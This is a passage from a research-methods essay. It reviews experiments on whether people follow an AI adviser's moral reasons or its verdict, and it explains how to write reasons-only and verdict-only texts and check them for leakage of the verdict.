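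The results with absurd reasons don't settle the question either, though they do show that people were reading the reasons. With the verdict held fixed, replacing good reasons with absurd ones changed the average answer by about 17 points, more than twice the effect of the verdict alone. Landes and colleagues take this to mean that people check advice for obvious faults and defer if they find none. But the result would also fit if people weighed the reasons all along, counted terrible ones against the option they were supposed to support, and gave a bare recommendation the benefit of the doubt. The two accounts imply different results in the reasons-only condition. Good reasons without a verdict should have little effect if people defer, because there is no recommendation to defer to (unless readers can guess it), but nearly as much effect as the full advice if people weigh the reasons. The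 movement away from the advice when the reasons were absurd is tentative evidence in any case, because Landes and colleagues had not predicted it.

Landes and colleagues cite the footbridge experiment as support, and both experiments found that reasons add little to a verdict. But both experiments also have the same gap, so their agreement does not fill it.

### A justification that made a difference

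The third experiment suggests the opposite. Venerina and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people answered a question after hearing a group of actors unanimously give a wrong answer. Their 165 participants, in Russia, judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group judged them unaided. The other three groups first heard answers that, on 12 of the dilemmas, went against what most people think. One group heard these answers from six actors on a video call. A second heard them from what they believed was an AI, though an assistant was actually playing recordings of a synthetic voice. A third heard the same supposed AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

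The justification raised conformity by a standardised difference (d) of 0.80, conventionally a large effect. On an index where Venerina and colleagues take lower scores to mean more conformity, people averaged 1.56 after hearing bare answers, 1.23 after hearing justified answers and 1.12 after hearing the human group. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Some evidence also suggests that people in the AI groups meant what they said. Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them down privately. The spoken answers differed from the written ones 56% of the time in the human group, but only 2.6% of the time with the AI that justified its answers.

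The description of the index leaves some doubt about which way this result runs, and that has to be settled before reconciling it with the other two studies. The index is the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of reference answers. If the reference answers are the ones the AI gave, a low score means conformity. But Venerina and colleagues say they derived the reference answers from the control group, whose typical answers the AI was supposed to contradict. Taken literally, that would make a low score a sign of independence, and the justifications would have made the AI less persuasive. The interviews afterwards favour the published reading, that justifications made the AI more persuasive. People who had heard only bare answers called the AI under-trained or said it understood nothing, while some who had heard justifications said it had guided them. Even so, anyone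 who wants to build on this result should first recompute it from the raw answers.

It is also unclear which verdicts the AI's answers moved people towards. Venerina and colleagues describe these answers as deontological, meaning they followed moral rules even when more people would die as a result. But one of their sample justifications favours an option because it "preserves more lives", and a participant remembered the AI as a machine that calculated how many people to save.

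If we accept the published reading, part of the conflict comes from how the studies express their results. A standardised difference divides the shift by the spread of people's scores. Averaging each person's answers over many dilemmas reduces noise and so shrinks that spread, which makes the same shift look larger than it would in a study with one dilemma. In raw terms, the justifications moved people by about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or 8% of the scale's length, with an interval from about 4% to 12%. The good reasons in the study by Landes and colleagues added about 3% of the slider's length and could have added as much as 7%, so the two ranges overlap. The footbridge experiment is harder to reconcile, because its arguments seem to have added a point at most.

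There are several possible explanations for what remains. One is that if an AI keeps giving answers that most people find wrong and never says why, listeners may well decide that it is broken. This can't be the full explanation, because Krügel's participants readily followed advice as strange as pushing someone off a footbridge without being given an argument. But they heard from the AI only once, while the people in Russia heard a dozen answers that went against common opinion, which is enough to lose patience with a machine that does not explain itself.

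Repetition may also matter because the justifications appealed to general principles and the dilemmas closely resembled each other. Someone who accepted a principle in the third dilemma could apply it in the tenth, so one justification could influence many judgments, whereas an argument about a single footbridge dilemma could influence only one. Venerina and colleagues could test both ideas with their existing data by checking whether the gap between the two AI groups was small in the early dilemmas and grew later.

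The justified answers were also longer than the bare ones, so people heard the AI's voice for longer. Unlike Landes and colleagues, Venerina and colleagues did not use filler to rule out an effect of length. Length alone is a weak explanation, though, because the arguments in the footbridge experiment also lengthened the advice without making it more influential. A synthetic voice that cites ethical principles may also seem more like a competent person than a screenshot does. In that case, the justifications could have raised conformity by increasing deference, and B − V would measure the opposite of what its name suggests.

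The last possibility is chance. The groups had about 41 people each, and large effects in small studies usually shrink in larger ones. Because of this and the doubt about the index, the footbridge experiment is better evidence of what a short argument adds to a single piece of advice, though it is poor evidence of what happens when people consult an AI about one case after another.

### The condition that nobody ran

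Other recent experiments on moral advice also leave out the reasons-only condition. Tamura and colleagues asked participants for their unaided judgments, then reminded each of them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT producing a text that argued against it from five perspectives. Participants read the text aloud and judged again. About 32% changed sides on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. But each text stated whether the sacrifice was appropriate, either before or while arguing for that verdict, so the condition combined a verdict with reasons. The experiment also had no comparison group that judged the cases twice without a counterargument, and some people close to the middle of the scale might have changed sides anyway.

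The differences between participants who changed sides and those who didn't offer some clues, but they don't show whether the reasons or the verdict changed people's minds. In Tamura and colleagues' data, general trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their judgment. This fits the finding that AdviceAI's record made no difference, and it counts against the simple idea that people defer to AI because they trust it. On the footbridge dilemma, older participants who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. They may have deferred because weighing the arguments was hard work, or they may equally have weighed the arguments and been unable to think of a reply.

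In the first of four studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) gave participants either no advice or advice with an explanation. Advice to respect moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to maximise the number of lives saved had little effect. This is a reason not to generalise from the footbridge experiment, where advice to sacrifice one person seemed so powerful. Wolff then varied how close the people in the dilemma were to the participant, whether two advisers agreed and whether the advice came before or after a first decision. Human and AI advice had similar effects throughout. Wolff concludes that people use advice as a shortcut, but the studies did not separate the explanation from the recommendation.

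| Study | Unaided | Verdict-only | Reasons-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Justification optional* | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 3 | First answers only | Yes, with filler | No | Yes |
| Venerina and colleagues | Yes, as a reference for scoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tamura and colleagues | First answers only | No | No | Yes |
| Wolff, Study 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

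A short search of two research databases found no moral experiment from 2025 or 2026 with a true reasons-only condition, though a longer search might find one. One candidate is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which concerns language models that argue consistently from either deontology or utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever has the best consequences overall. The study would qualify only if the models defended their principles without giving verdicts on the cases that participants judged.

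The nearest precedent is older and involves no AI. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for the option they had chosen, the other option, or both, and then decide whether to revise their choice. No adviser gave a verdict, so any change of mind had to come from the reasons or from thinking again. As the title indicates, Stanley and colleagues doubted that reasons change many minds. If the same is true of an AI's reasons, R − N will be small and the conclusion that Landes and colleagues drew will look much stronger. But people who have just committed themselves to an answer are hard to persuade, and people who ask an AI for advice often haven't made up their minds.

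## Experiments that give reasons and withhold the answer

Outside morality, several researchers have given people an adviser's reasons but withheld its answer. Most used questions with a right answer, such as which of two meals contains more fat. This let them measure accuracy (how often people answer correctly) and learning (how well they later answer a similar question without help), which a moral study can't. N, R, V and B record agreement with the adviser, which is different from both.

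### Choosing between meals

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured accuracy and learning. They showed people two meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions with different meals. Participants answered the first question alone, the second with whatever help the experiment was testing, and the third alone again, as a transfer case.

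The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. In the first experiment, it gave a recommendation and the fact behind it. In the second, people chose a meal before they saw the recommendation and the fact, and could then change their minds. In the third, it gave only the fact. The same people also answered some questions with minimal feedback, which told them only whether they had been right.

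Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible, so someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5. The persuasion rate uses the same arithmetic.

| What the assistant gave | People | Gain with help | Minimal feedback | Gain on the later question | Minimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 251 | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after a first choice | 268 | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
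| Fact only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time, but only the fact by itself left them measurably better at the later question. This result held in a replication with a new sample. Gajos and Mamykina argue that a person who reads only "milk is a significant source of carbohydrates" has to look for the milk and work out what follows, while a person who also has a recommendation can click on it.

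The fact alone and the fact with a recommendation were tested in different experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers. The difference between the experiments is probably still real, because the replication used only volunteers and all the experiments included a comparison condition in which people read the fact after answering. In the first experiment, people learned significantly less from the recommendation and fact (0.206) than from this delayed explanation (0.325). In the third, they learned about as much from the fact alone (0.342) as from the delayed explanation (0.320).

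The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants had read that it sometimes erred. Accuracy was therefore the same as agreement with the assistant, so the gap between 0.422 and 0.158 can stand in for R − N. But this also means we can't distinguish participants who thought about the fact from those who would have accepted any fact. The explanation also nearly revealed the answer. If the question is which meal has more fat and the assistant mentions avocados, the meal with avocado is an obvious guess. Some of the gain could come from people following a recommendation they had inferred.

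Learning is harder to explain in that way, because guessing which answer the assistant favors doesn't help people once it is gone. But people learned a fact about food, which they accepted on the assistant's word and then applied themselves. They deferred about the fact but not the conclusion, a combination Howell finds fairly harmless.

Participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the fact alone (0.388) than those who enjoy it less (0.255). A reasons-only text takes effort to work through, so its measured effect will depend on who signs up for the study.

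People can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for others with an AI's help. Some read a list of the features that supported the AI's choice. Others read why that choice was better than the one people commonly make. The second kind improved unaided decisions more, even though it came with a recommendation. So when reasons seem to add nothing to an answer, they may have been the wrong reasons for that reader. Somebody tempted by $300 for a laptop may need to hear why the uncle's trust outweighs the extra money, not just a list of points in the uncle's favour. The study had no group that saw an explanation without the recommendation.

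### Evidence for and against

Kornowicz's four-condition income experiment tested a proposal that Miller made in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". Miller thought that people barely engage with explanations that come with a recommendation. Miller proposed that an AI should narrow the options to the most likely few and give evidence for and against each, without recommending any. For example, a doctor would learn that diseases A and C are the most probable, then decide which to look into and when. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, contrasts evaluative AI with the usual approach, "recommend and defend". Miller meant the proposal for fairly high-stakes decisions that people rarely face, a description that fits many moral dilemmas.

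Kornowicz's 375 participants each judged four strangers from 20 personal characteristics, such as age and education. The evidence was bar charts and text showing which characteristics made a high income more likely and which made it less likely. Lower scores mean greater accuracy.

| Condition | People | Average score | Seconds per stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
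| Evidence | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Estimate and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that evidence on request, the condition closest to Miller's proposal, would produce the best estimates. It ranked last, though the scores did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.154). The times did differ significantly. All three groups with evidence took longer than people who worked alone or saw only the estimate, so those groups were evidently reading the evidence. In the on-request group, 57 of the 91 participants opened evidence in every round.

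Reading the evidence may also have replaced some of people's own thinking. When asked how they had decided, 92% of those who worked alone named at least one characteristic of the strangers, compared with 51% to 66% in the groups with AI help. Part of that gap could be because people with AI help could write about the AI instead.

The null result on accuracy is weak evidence about influence. The AI's score was 0.178, so a participant who copied it every time would have beaten the average unaided participant by only 0.022. With groups of this size, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.017, so even if everyone had copied the AI, the improvement would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Agreement with the AI would be a better measure. Kornowicz has published the data, so anyone could calculate how far each person's estimate fell from the AI's and compare the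 groups. This would provide the kind of four-condition test that moral research lacks.

Le and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a little earlier. According to Kornowicz, they asked people to classify houses as low-, medium- or high-priced, and found that showing evidence for several possible answers improved their decisions without slowing them down. Participants saw some of the evidence by default and judged from six features instead of 20, which may have made the evidence easier to use. The study compared this method with recommendations and with explanations alone, but had no group that decided without help.

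Earlier accuracy studies that Kornowicz reviews are no more consistent. In one text-classification experiment, highlighting the relevant words helped slightly, and adding the AI's answer helped further. In a later one, the explanations helped, but adding the answer made no further difference. In a third, where the AI was less accurate than the participants, neither helped. Some of this variation is to be expected, because how much following an AI improves accuracy depends on how much more accurate the AI is than its users.

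### When the answer stays in view

Much of the newer research never withholds the answer, so it can only estimate the effect of adding reasons to an answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people puzzles in which one panel is missing from a grid of abstract shapes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer after seeing each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after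 the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

Since the answer always came first, this result has the same gap as the experiments on moral advice.

The same researchers got a very different result with verbal logic. They gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5%.

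Deference cannot explain that second figure, because a participant who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%. The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and more likely to replace its wrong ones with the correct solution (47.5% against 27.5%). If it had worked only as a cue to trust the AI, people should have accepted more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. The groups had only 20 people each, but the results are consistent with readers checking the argument. Explanations of the shape puzzles gave them much less to check.

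Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured whether people chose to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim, which is close to agreeing with it. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with the AI's verdict of true or false, and could open the two documents it was based on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the verdict.

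Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source, and on the AI's judgment in 41%. Self-reports can be inaccurate, but the click records support these. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People without a written explanation were the most likely to open every document, which suggests that the others used the explanation instead of the documents.

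The pretests for this study may be more useful to someone designing an experiment than its main result. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true. In the first three sessions, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Three people are too few to prove much, but the episode illustrates how the wording of a task can push participants towards or away from an adviser's verdict. In a study of moral advice, asking "Do you agree with the AI?" may draw attention to the verdict in a way that asking "What should the seller do?" would not.

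Partial answers can act as cues too. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices while an AI's overall advice stayed on screen. People followed the advice more when they also saw that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two readings agreed. Four moral considerations that all favour the uncle might persuade people in the same way, by seeming unanimous.

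### Experts who may not give a conclusion

American law has something like a reasons-only condition. Since 1984, federal rules have barred mental health experts in criminal trials from giving an opinion on the defendant's legal sanity. They can describe the defendant's condition, and the jury decides whether the defendant was insane.

Fulero and Finkel (1991), in *Barring Ultimate Issue Testimony*, tested whether the restriction matters. Each mock juror received one of ten versions of an insanity case, in which experts testified for the defence, the prosecution, both sides or neither. The experts gave only a diagnosis, went as far as the question just before the final one, or said outright whether the defendant was sane. The experiment measured the jurors' own verdicts, which had no right answer, so it is closer to moral advice than the experiments about meals and incomes.

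How far the experts went toward stating a conclusion did not affect the pattern of verdicts, so B − R was about zero. The findings may have been persuasive enough by themselves, the jurors may have supplied the missing conclusion, or the experts may have influenced nobody. Fulero and Finkel found some evidence for the second explanation. Jurors seemed to infer conclusions that the experts had not given, or to remember hearing them.

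That is not surprising, given how much a finding can reveal. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts a Senate discussion of a hypothetical mother who kills her child in the belief that it is the devil. A psychiatrist said that an expert should report whether she truly held that belief. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether such a finding would not already settle what she knew and intended. Buchanan describes lawyers' attempts to get round the rule by inviting jurors to make the inference, or by asking experts about invented cases that mimic the one on trial. Rogers and Ewing (1989), in *Ultimate Opinion Prescriptions*, had argued that removing experts' conclusions would not achieve what its supporters wanted.

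A researcher who finds R close to B in a moral study therefore has to rule out this kind of leakage before attributing the result to the reasons.

### Arguments about who is married

Logic problems show that these comparisons can detect an effect of reasons. In one problem, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, but the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

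In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave this problem to people online in 2014 and then showed each of them another participant's argument for a different answer. They measured whether people switched answers, which captures agreement as well as accuracy. Of the 166 people who had made the usual mistake, 65 (39%) switched to the right answer, and none of the 19 who had been right switched to the wrong one. When they repeated the experiment with arguments picked at random from those earlier participants had written, 49% of the people who were wrong switched.

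Every argument came with its answer, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer. Trouche and colleagues came closer with a further control. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which is impossible to tell, and showed people the same two arguments, one for "yes" and one for "cannot be determined". On the original problem, 21 of the 50 people who had started with the wrong answer changed their minds. On the altered problem, only 1 of the 26 who had started with the right answer did. If people had been following the "yes", or a confident-sounding paragraph, the altered question should have made little difference.

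Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested the effect of bare answers in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They put 226 students into 12 groups. In six groups, students could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak, while in the other six they could discuss them. Accuracy on the marriage problem rose sharply with discussion and did not improve in the silent groups. On a second problem, about the price of a bat and a ball, accuracy rose much faster with discussion.

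This compares V with B, and here B − V is large. But the difference probably exaggerates the weakness of a bare answer. Most people get the marriage problem wrong, so students in the silent groups mostly saw wrong answers, and following the majority would not have helped them. A bare "yes" from an AI might have helped them more.

Another of their experiments gave people a single message supporting the right answer. Some received a complete argument, which persuaded 49.6% of those who had started with the usual wrong answer. Others received a fragment that was little more than the answer with a hint, such as the remark that the statement would be true whatever Linda's marital status. The fragments persuaded 22.2%.

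Of the 26 people whom the fragment persuaded, 18 wrote out the complete argument when asked to justify their new answer, although they had never seen it. Their justifications showed that they had used the hint to find the reasons for themselves, as Ruth might have done with a bare verdict. Asking for a justification works well as a test here because a complete argument is easy to recognise and hard to produce without understanding, but a respectable reason for keeping a promise is much easier to come up with after the fact.

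### Questions without an answer key

Trouche and colleagues stress that arguments prevail so reliably only when people can recognise a correct solution once they see it. Argument has less of an advantage even on some problems with an accepted answer. Earlier research found that, on probability problems over which experts had long disagreed, arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. In a puzzle about buying and selling a stamp, ten-year-olds who had the right answer often gave way to more confident classmates. When people estimate quantities or make other judgments that nobody can prove, they tend to give confident opinions more weight.

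Most moral questions are at that end of the range, so we should expect the reasons in a moral study to persuade fewer people than the argument about Linda did, and the verdict to matter more.

A small effect of reasons is also harder to interpret when the advice is moral. Anyone who understands the argument about Linda has to accept the answer, so a person who still says "cannot be determined" has not understood it. But a reader of the laptop advice can understand that the uncle's trust matters, give it weight, and still prefer the $300. If R − N is small, the participants may have ignored the reasons or considered them and found them insufficient. Accuracy can't show which, whereas in the LSAT result people showed that they were thinking by outscoring their adviser.

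The control with the altered question does carry over. A researcher can keep the AI's advice word for word and change the case so that its reasons no longer apply. Suppose the uncle has since bought another laptop and told the seller to forget their deal. Keeping his trust is now hardly a reason to sell to him for $200. Participants who weigh reasons should follow the advice much less often than in the original case, while those who defer to the AI should follow it almost as often. The researcher needs to know only that the reason is now much weaker, not which sale is right. People who never see the AI's advice can confirm beforehand that the change weakens the reason.

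## Writing the reasons-only and verdict-only texts

The reasons-only and verdict-only texts are both harder to write than they seem. The example here is the laptop case, with an invented AI that recommends selling to the uncle.

### Establishing that the AI has a verdict

A researcher who asks a chatbot about the laptop only once may get a verdict that depends on how the question was worded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four language models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When they asked a model the same question three times, at least one answer differed in 4% to 13% of disputes, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about what repetition alone would produce. Retelling the same events from a different point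 of view altered 24%. In a test on 100 disputes, asking for the explanation before the verdict altered 23%.

These models had five verdicts to choose from, including that everyone was at fault or that nobody was, so their verdicts could vary in more ways than those of an AI choosing between an uncle and a stranger. Newer models with only two options are more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models available in spring 2026 on 100 moral scenarios. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave both wordings the same verdict at least nine times out of ten. Switching on a model's reasoning mode changed between 1% and 9% of its verdicts.

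Two-option questions can bias a model's answers, though. A model that answers yes to "do you approve?" should answer no to "do you oppose?", but often it doesn't. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations, on twenty moral dilemmas. Every configuration was biased towards something other than the merits, such as the word "no", the option printed first, or approval itself. The bias was strongest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model record which option they had chosen. Nearly all the answers (97.5%) committed to an option, and recording models from two different families never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer.

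For the laptop, this suggests asking an open question, "What should the seller do?", in a fresh conversation each time. The researcher could write three wordings, at least one of them in the seller's own voice, and run each one ten times with the uncle mentioned first and ten times with the stranger first, giving 60 answers. If 57 favour the uncle, the AI has a verdict. If only 38 do, the result is not much better than a coin toss, and it would be misleading to write that "the AI concluded" anything. The researcher should choose the cut-off for a verdict before looking at the answers, and should record the exact model version, since a later one may answer differently.

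Keeping only the cases with steady verdicts will tend to select cases on which people also agree, because the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested wavered most on ambiguous disputes. When people already agree, a ceiling effect leaves little to measure. Usable cases are those where the AI's verdict is steady but people disagree, and finding a few probably means screening many dilemmas.

### Collecting the reasons

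The AI can write its reasons before or after it gives a verdict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call an explanation "reasoning" when the model writes it from the question alone and "rationalizing" when the model writes it to fit an answer. An AI that has already said "sell to the uncle" will write a defence of selling to the uncle. An AI that lists considerations first has no verdict to defend yet, but it may reach a different verdict from the one it would have given straight away. In the test by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models blamed everyone or nobody in 20.5% of verdicts when they explained first, and in 15.2% when they gave the verdict first.

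Considerations the AI writes before giving its verdict are the better starting point, because the researcher can then truthfully tell participants that the AI was asked for considerations, not a recommendation. This gives participants less reason to look for one. Reasons written after the verdict are also worth collecting for comparison. A point that appears only in the later lists may be padding, or it may be essential to the AI's argument.

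One list of each kind isn't enough, because reasons vary more than verdicts. In all five of Madur's models, turning on reasoning mode changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis more often than it changed the verdict (in 9% to 19% of scenarios). Twenty lists would show which points recur.

Many of the points will be boilerplate that would suit nearly any case, such as "Integrity matters." In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models respond to six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and used another model to place each response on Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. Most responses to each dilemma appealed to abstract principles, and 86% of all responses fell in the top two stages, compared with perhaps a fifth of human adults. A point specific to this case, such as "The uncle may have stopped looking for another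 laptop," gives a reader something to weigh.

The researcher also has to choose between the AI's case for its verdict and a list of reasons on both sides. A one-sided case, like the advice that Landes and colleagues used, presents the argument at full strength, but almost any reader could infer the verdict from it, so it makes a poor reasons-only text. A two-sided list reveals less about the verdict, but it can misrepresent the AI's view. If the AI thought the uncle's trust mattered far more than $100, the list would still present the two as if they were equal.

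### Removing the conclusion

Deleting the recommendation is not enough to make advice reasons-only, because the rest of the text can still imply the verdict. Landes and colleagues' advice in favour of the uncle has no sentence telling the reader to sell to him, but it opens with "Honoring your promise to your uncle" and describes trust and integrity as "values that transcend any monetary gain". The whole paragraph presupposes the conclusion, so a researcher who wanted a reasons-only version would have to write a new text.

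Suppose the invented AI answers, "Sell the laptop to your uncle. You gave him your word, and he may have stopped looking for another one. An extra $100 would be nice, but it isn't worth losing his trust." Even without the first sentence, readers can tell what the verdict is. "Would be nice, but" plays down the money, and the last clause restates the verdict. The answer also gives three reasons to sell to the uncle and only one to sell to the stranger, and it ends with a reason that favors the uncle.

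A better text borrows another point in the stranger's favour from the lists that the AI wrote before its verdict, and states everything flatly.

- The seller has already given the uncle their word.
- The uncle may have stopped looking for another laptop.
- The stranger would pay the seller an extra $100.
- The uncle could probably find a similar laptop elsewhere.

Each side now has two points of nine words each, and the order of the points can vary randomly between participants. Words that rank the points, such as "only", "but" and "outweighs", are gone.

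The number of words given to each side in a reasons-only text may reveal the AI's verdict. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used only six surface features of an answer, such as its word count. On one widely used set of questions about invented facts, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.973, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher with dozens of dilemmas can similarly test whether the word counts for each side predict the AI's verdict.

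### Testing for leakage

Readers may be able to work out the verdict even from a text that looks neutral, and the researcher who wrote it is likely to miss this. Testing whether the text reveals the verdict requires fresh raters who will not take part in the main study.

Suppose the researcher wants to keep the AI's remark about trust and adds a fifth point to the draft, "An extra $100 is easier to replace than the uncle's trust." One group of 100 raters reads only the dilemma and guesses what the AI recommended, and 58% guess correctly. Another 100 read the dilemma and the draft, and 83% guess correctly. Leakage is the difference, 25 points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 37. Comparing 83% with the 50% expected by chance would overstate leakage, because people already have some idea of what chatbots tend to recommend.

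Leakage of 25 points could make deference look like an effect of the reasons. In the invented study where the verdict caused the rise in agreement, stating the verdict raised agreement by 25 points (V − N). It also raised the share of people who could correctly say what the AI concluded by 42 points, from 58% to 100%. If guessing the verdict correctly affected agreement as much as being told it, a rise of 25 points in correct guesses would raise agreement by 25 × 25 ÷ 42, or about 15 points. A guess is probably less compelling than a plain statement, so the real figure should be lower. Still, a researcher who used this draft and found an R − N of 15 points could not rule out that readers had deferred to a verdict they had guessed.

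This test can penalise a text for giving good reasons, which should favour one side. A rater who finds the uncle's side more convincing will naturally assume that a sensible AI did too, and so will guess its verdict correctly. A text might pass the test perfectly only because its reasons were too weak to favour either side.

The remedy is to ask raters what the AI concluded and, as a separate question, what the seller should do. The table shows how the raters in the example might have answered.

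| 100 raters who read | Favour the uncle | Of these, guess the AI chose the uncle | Favour the stranger | Of these, guess the AI chose the uncle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 40 | 30 | 60 | 28 |
| The dilemma and the draft | 55 | 52 | 45 | 31 |

The draft seems to have persuaded about 15 raters, and some of the rise in correct guesses comes from them. But correct guesses also rose among raters who favour the stranger, from 47% (28 of 60) to 69% (31 of 45). The draft hadn't persuaded these raters, yet many of them could tell which way the AI leaned. They may differ from the raters who favour the stranger without reading the draft, so the comparison is imperfect. It still makes the fifth point suspect, and the researcher can test the draft again without that point.

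Hase and colleagues faced a similar problem when measuring how much a machine's explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. They didn't want to give credit to explanations that merely restate the answer, so they counted an explanation as leaking if an observer, played by another language model, could predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. By this measure, about 85% of explanations written by people leaked on a set of common-sense questions, and 97% leaked on a set of questions about pairs of sentences.

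Hase and colleagues did not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation. They adjusted for it by calculating how much the explanations improved the observer's predictions, separately for those that leaked and those that did not, and then averaging the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ is the average improvement for explanations that do not leak, and LAS₁ is the average for those that do. Weighting the two equally keeps the leaking explanations, which are far more common, from dominating the overall score.

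A moral study with 20 or 30 dilemmas can borrow the idea by reporting R − N separately for texts that leak a lot about the verdict and texts that leak little. If reasons still change people's judgments when the text leaks little, deference to a guessed verdict is not a good explanation. A larger effect among the leakier texts would be less conclusive, because those texts may also contain better reasons.

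### Checking that nothing essential was lost

Editing a reasons-only text to reduce leakage can remove the argument. The point about trust and money gave away the verdict, but it was also where the AI explained why the uncle's side should win. Without it, the text lists the considerations but not how much each one matters. If participants then don't change their judgments, the researcher may conclude that people ignore the AI's reasons when participants never saw the main one.

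Researchers can't rely on readers to notice the gap. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people checking an AI's moral reasoning detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or made-up facts. Their agreement and trust also depended more on whether they endorsed the verdict than on whether they had found an error. Some seem to have taken a verdict they disliked as a sign of faulty reasoning. People who judge the quality of the reasons should therefore not see the verdict.

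Another check is to give the dilemma and the reasons-only text to a copy of the model with no memory of the earlier conversations, and see whether it reaches the same verdict. The same verdict alone would not show that the text is complete. The first step established that the model favours the uncle in 57 of 60 runs with no text at all, so 58 of 60 with the text would be little different. A fall to 35 would mean that the edited reasons lead the model away from its own conclusion.

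A model that starts out undecided makes a better test. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that an explanation written by one model often leads other models to the same answer. Suppose a second model favours the uncle in 24 of 60 runs when it sees the dilemma alone, in 27 when it also sees the four plain points, and in 49 when it sees the fifth as well. In that case, the four points leave out most of what made the AI's case persuasive, at least to another model.

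The second model should answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, because a model that fills in missing steps will make an incomplete text look complete. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models on growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning. On competition mathematics, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, their first correct answer came at or after the point where the text stated the answer in 94.5% of cases. When they could continue the reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before that point, because they filled in the missing steps. On general-knowledge questions, the weaker models often succeeded by drawing on what they already knew, which is why the comparison with the dilemma alone matters.

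A model can also pick up a leaked verdict and follow it, so the researcher should not tell the model that the points came from an AI. Even then, what is enough for a model may not be enough for a person.

Sometimes no text passes both tests, because the sentence that carries the argument also reveals the verdict. The best course then is to run two reasons-only groups, one with the four plain points and one with the fifth added. If the four points alone change people's views, leakage is unlikely to be the cause. If neither text does, the researcher can't attribute the result to a missing argument.

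### Writing the verdict-only text

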